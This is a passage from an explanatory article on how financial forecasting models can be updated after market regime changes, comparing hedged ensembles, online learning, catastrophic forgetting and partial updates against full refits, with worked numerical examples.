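Wong and Barahona got better results with a hedge. They favoured the stocks on which the first-layer models disagreed most, but only when this had worked on average over an earlier 50-week period. During the setback, the correlation between forecasts and later returns was 0.014 with the hedge, about zero for the simple average and −0.006 for Numerai's example model. This evidence covers only 20 weeks, which they chose after seeing the losses, and the hedge worked less well with their other sets of models.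 They also report that regularly refitting their tree models improved performance significantly compared with frozen copies, so the second layer supplements refitting rather than replacing it.

The asset manager BlackRock also uses online learning. In the Risk.net article *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, Jeff Shen, co-chief investment officer of BlackRock's systematic investment team, says the hard part is judging how much new information should change the parameters. BlackRock compares today's market with past periods across 300 variables, measuring similarity by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), and updates its models accordingly. The article gives no figures on how well this works.

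A shock to a few variables can barely change a distance measured across so many. If the 300 variables were independent and each had a variance of 1, the typical distance between two unrelated dates would be √600, or about 24.5. A move of ten standard deviations in one variable would raise this only to √700, or about 26.5. Real market variables tend to move together in a crisis, which makes the change easier to see, but a forecaster may still need to give some variables more weight.

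Online learning can also erase what a model learned from older data. With a learning rate of 0.02 and daily data, observations more than 250 days old have a combined weight of only 0.6%. Within a year of a crisis, the model can lose almost everything it learned from it and would have to relearn it in the next one. Neural network researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

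A forecaster can limit forgetting by mixing old data into each update. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) compares training from scratch with fine-tuning on all the data, on only the newest data, and on a mixture that samples the newest data more often. Fine-tuning on less data can also help. Kronos's parameters changed by 0.8% to 1.4% when it was fine-tuned on the matched 10%, compared with 3.8% to 5.8% on all the data. Nguyen and colleagues treat the smaller change as a sign of less forgetting, but they did not directly test what the model had forgotten. Retrieval avoids forgetting because it stores the old episodes.

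### When a partial update is better than a full refit

A partial update is most useful when the change is simple and new data are scarce. The model in the earlier example has 20 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a predictable variance of 0.05. If a break halves every coefficient, the frozen model's forecasts are twice as large as they should be, which adds 0.0125 to its squared error.

The forecaster could multiply all the forecasts by a single number estimated from post-break data. With $n$ post-break observations, this adds an estimation error of about $1/n$, so the rescaled model beats the frozen model after 80 observations. Refitting all 20 coefficients on post-break data adds an error of about $20/n$, so the refitted model needs 1,600 observations to beat the frozen one. The example is realistic, since the returns to published predictors fell by 58% on average in McLean and Pontiff's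 study. But if some coefficients change sign while others stay the same, no single multiplier can correct the model, and the forecaster needs a fuller refit and enough data to estimate it.

The choice of update should depend on what has changed. New normalisation settings suit a change in the scale of the inputs. Retrieval or matched fine-tuning suits a return to familiar conditions, and online learning suits gradual drift when outcomes arrive quickly. A full refit is usually better when the relation between many inputs and the outcome has changed and there are enough data.

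A partial update also saves a lot of computing for a large network, but almost none for a HAR model. The forecaster can combine the two approaches by updating the model after each observation and retraining it fully from time to time, as Dasari does in some experiments.

None of the financial studies in this section tested a partial update against the full refit it would replace on the same dates. Until one does, a forecaster who relies on partial updates should also run a frozen copy and a fully refitted copy of the model. Comparing the updated model's forecasts with those of the frozen copy would show whether an update has done harm, and comparing them with those of the refitted copy would show when there are enough new data for a full refit to do better.
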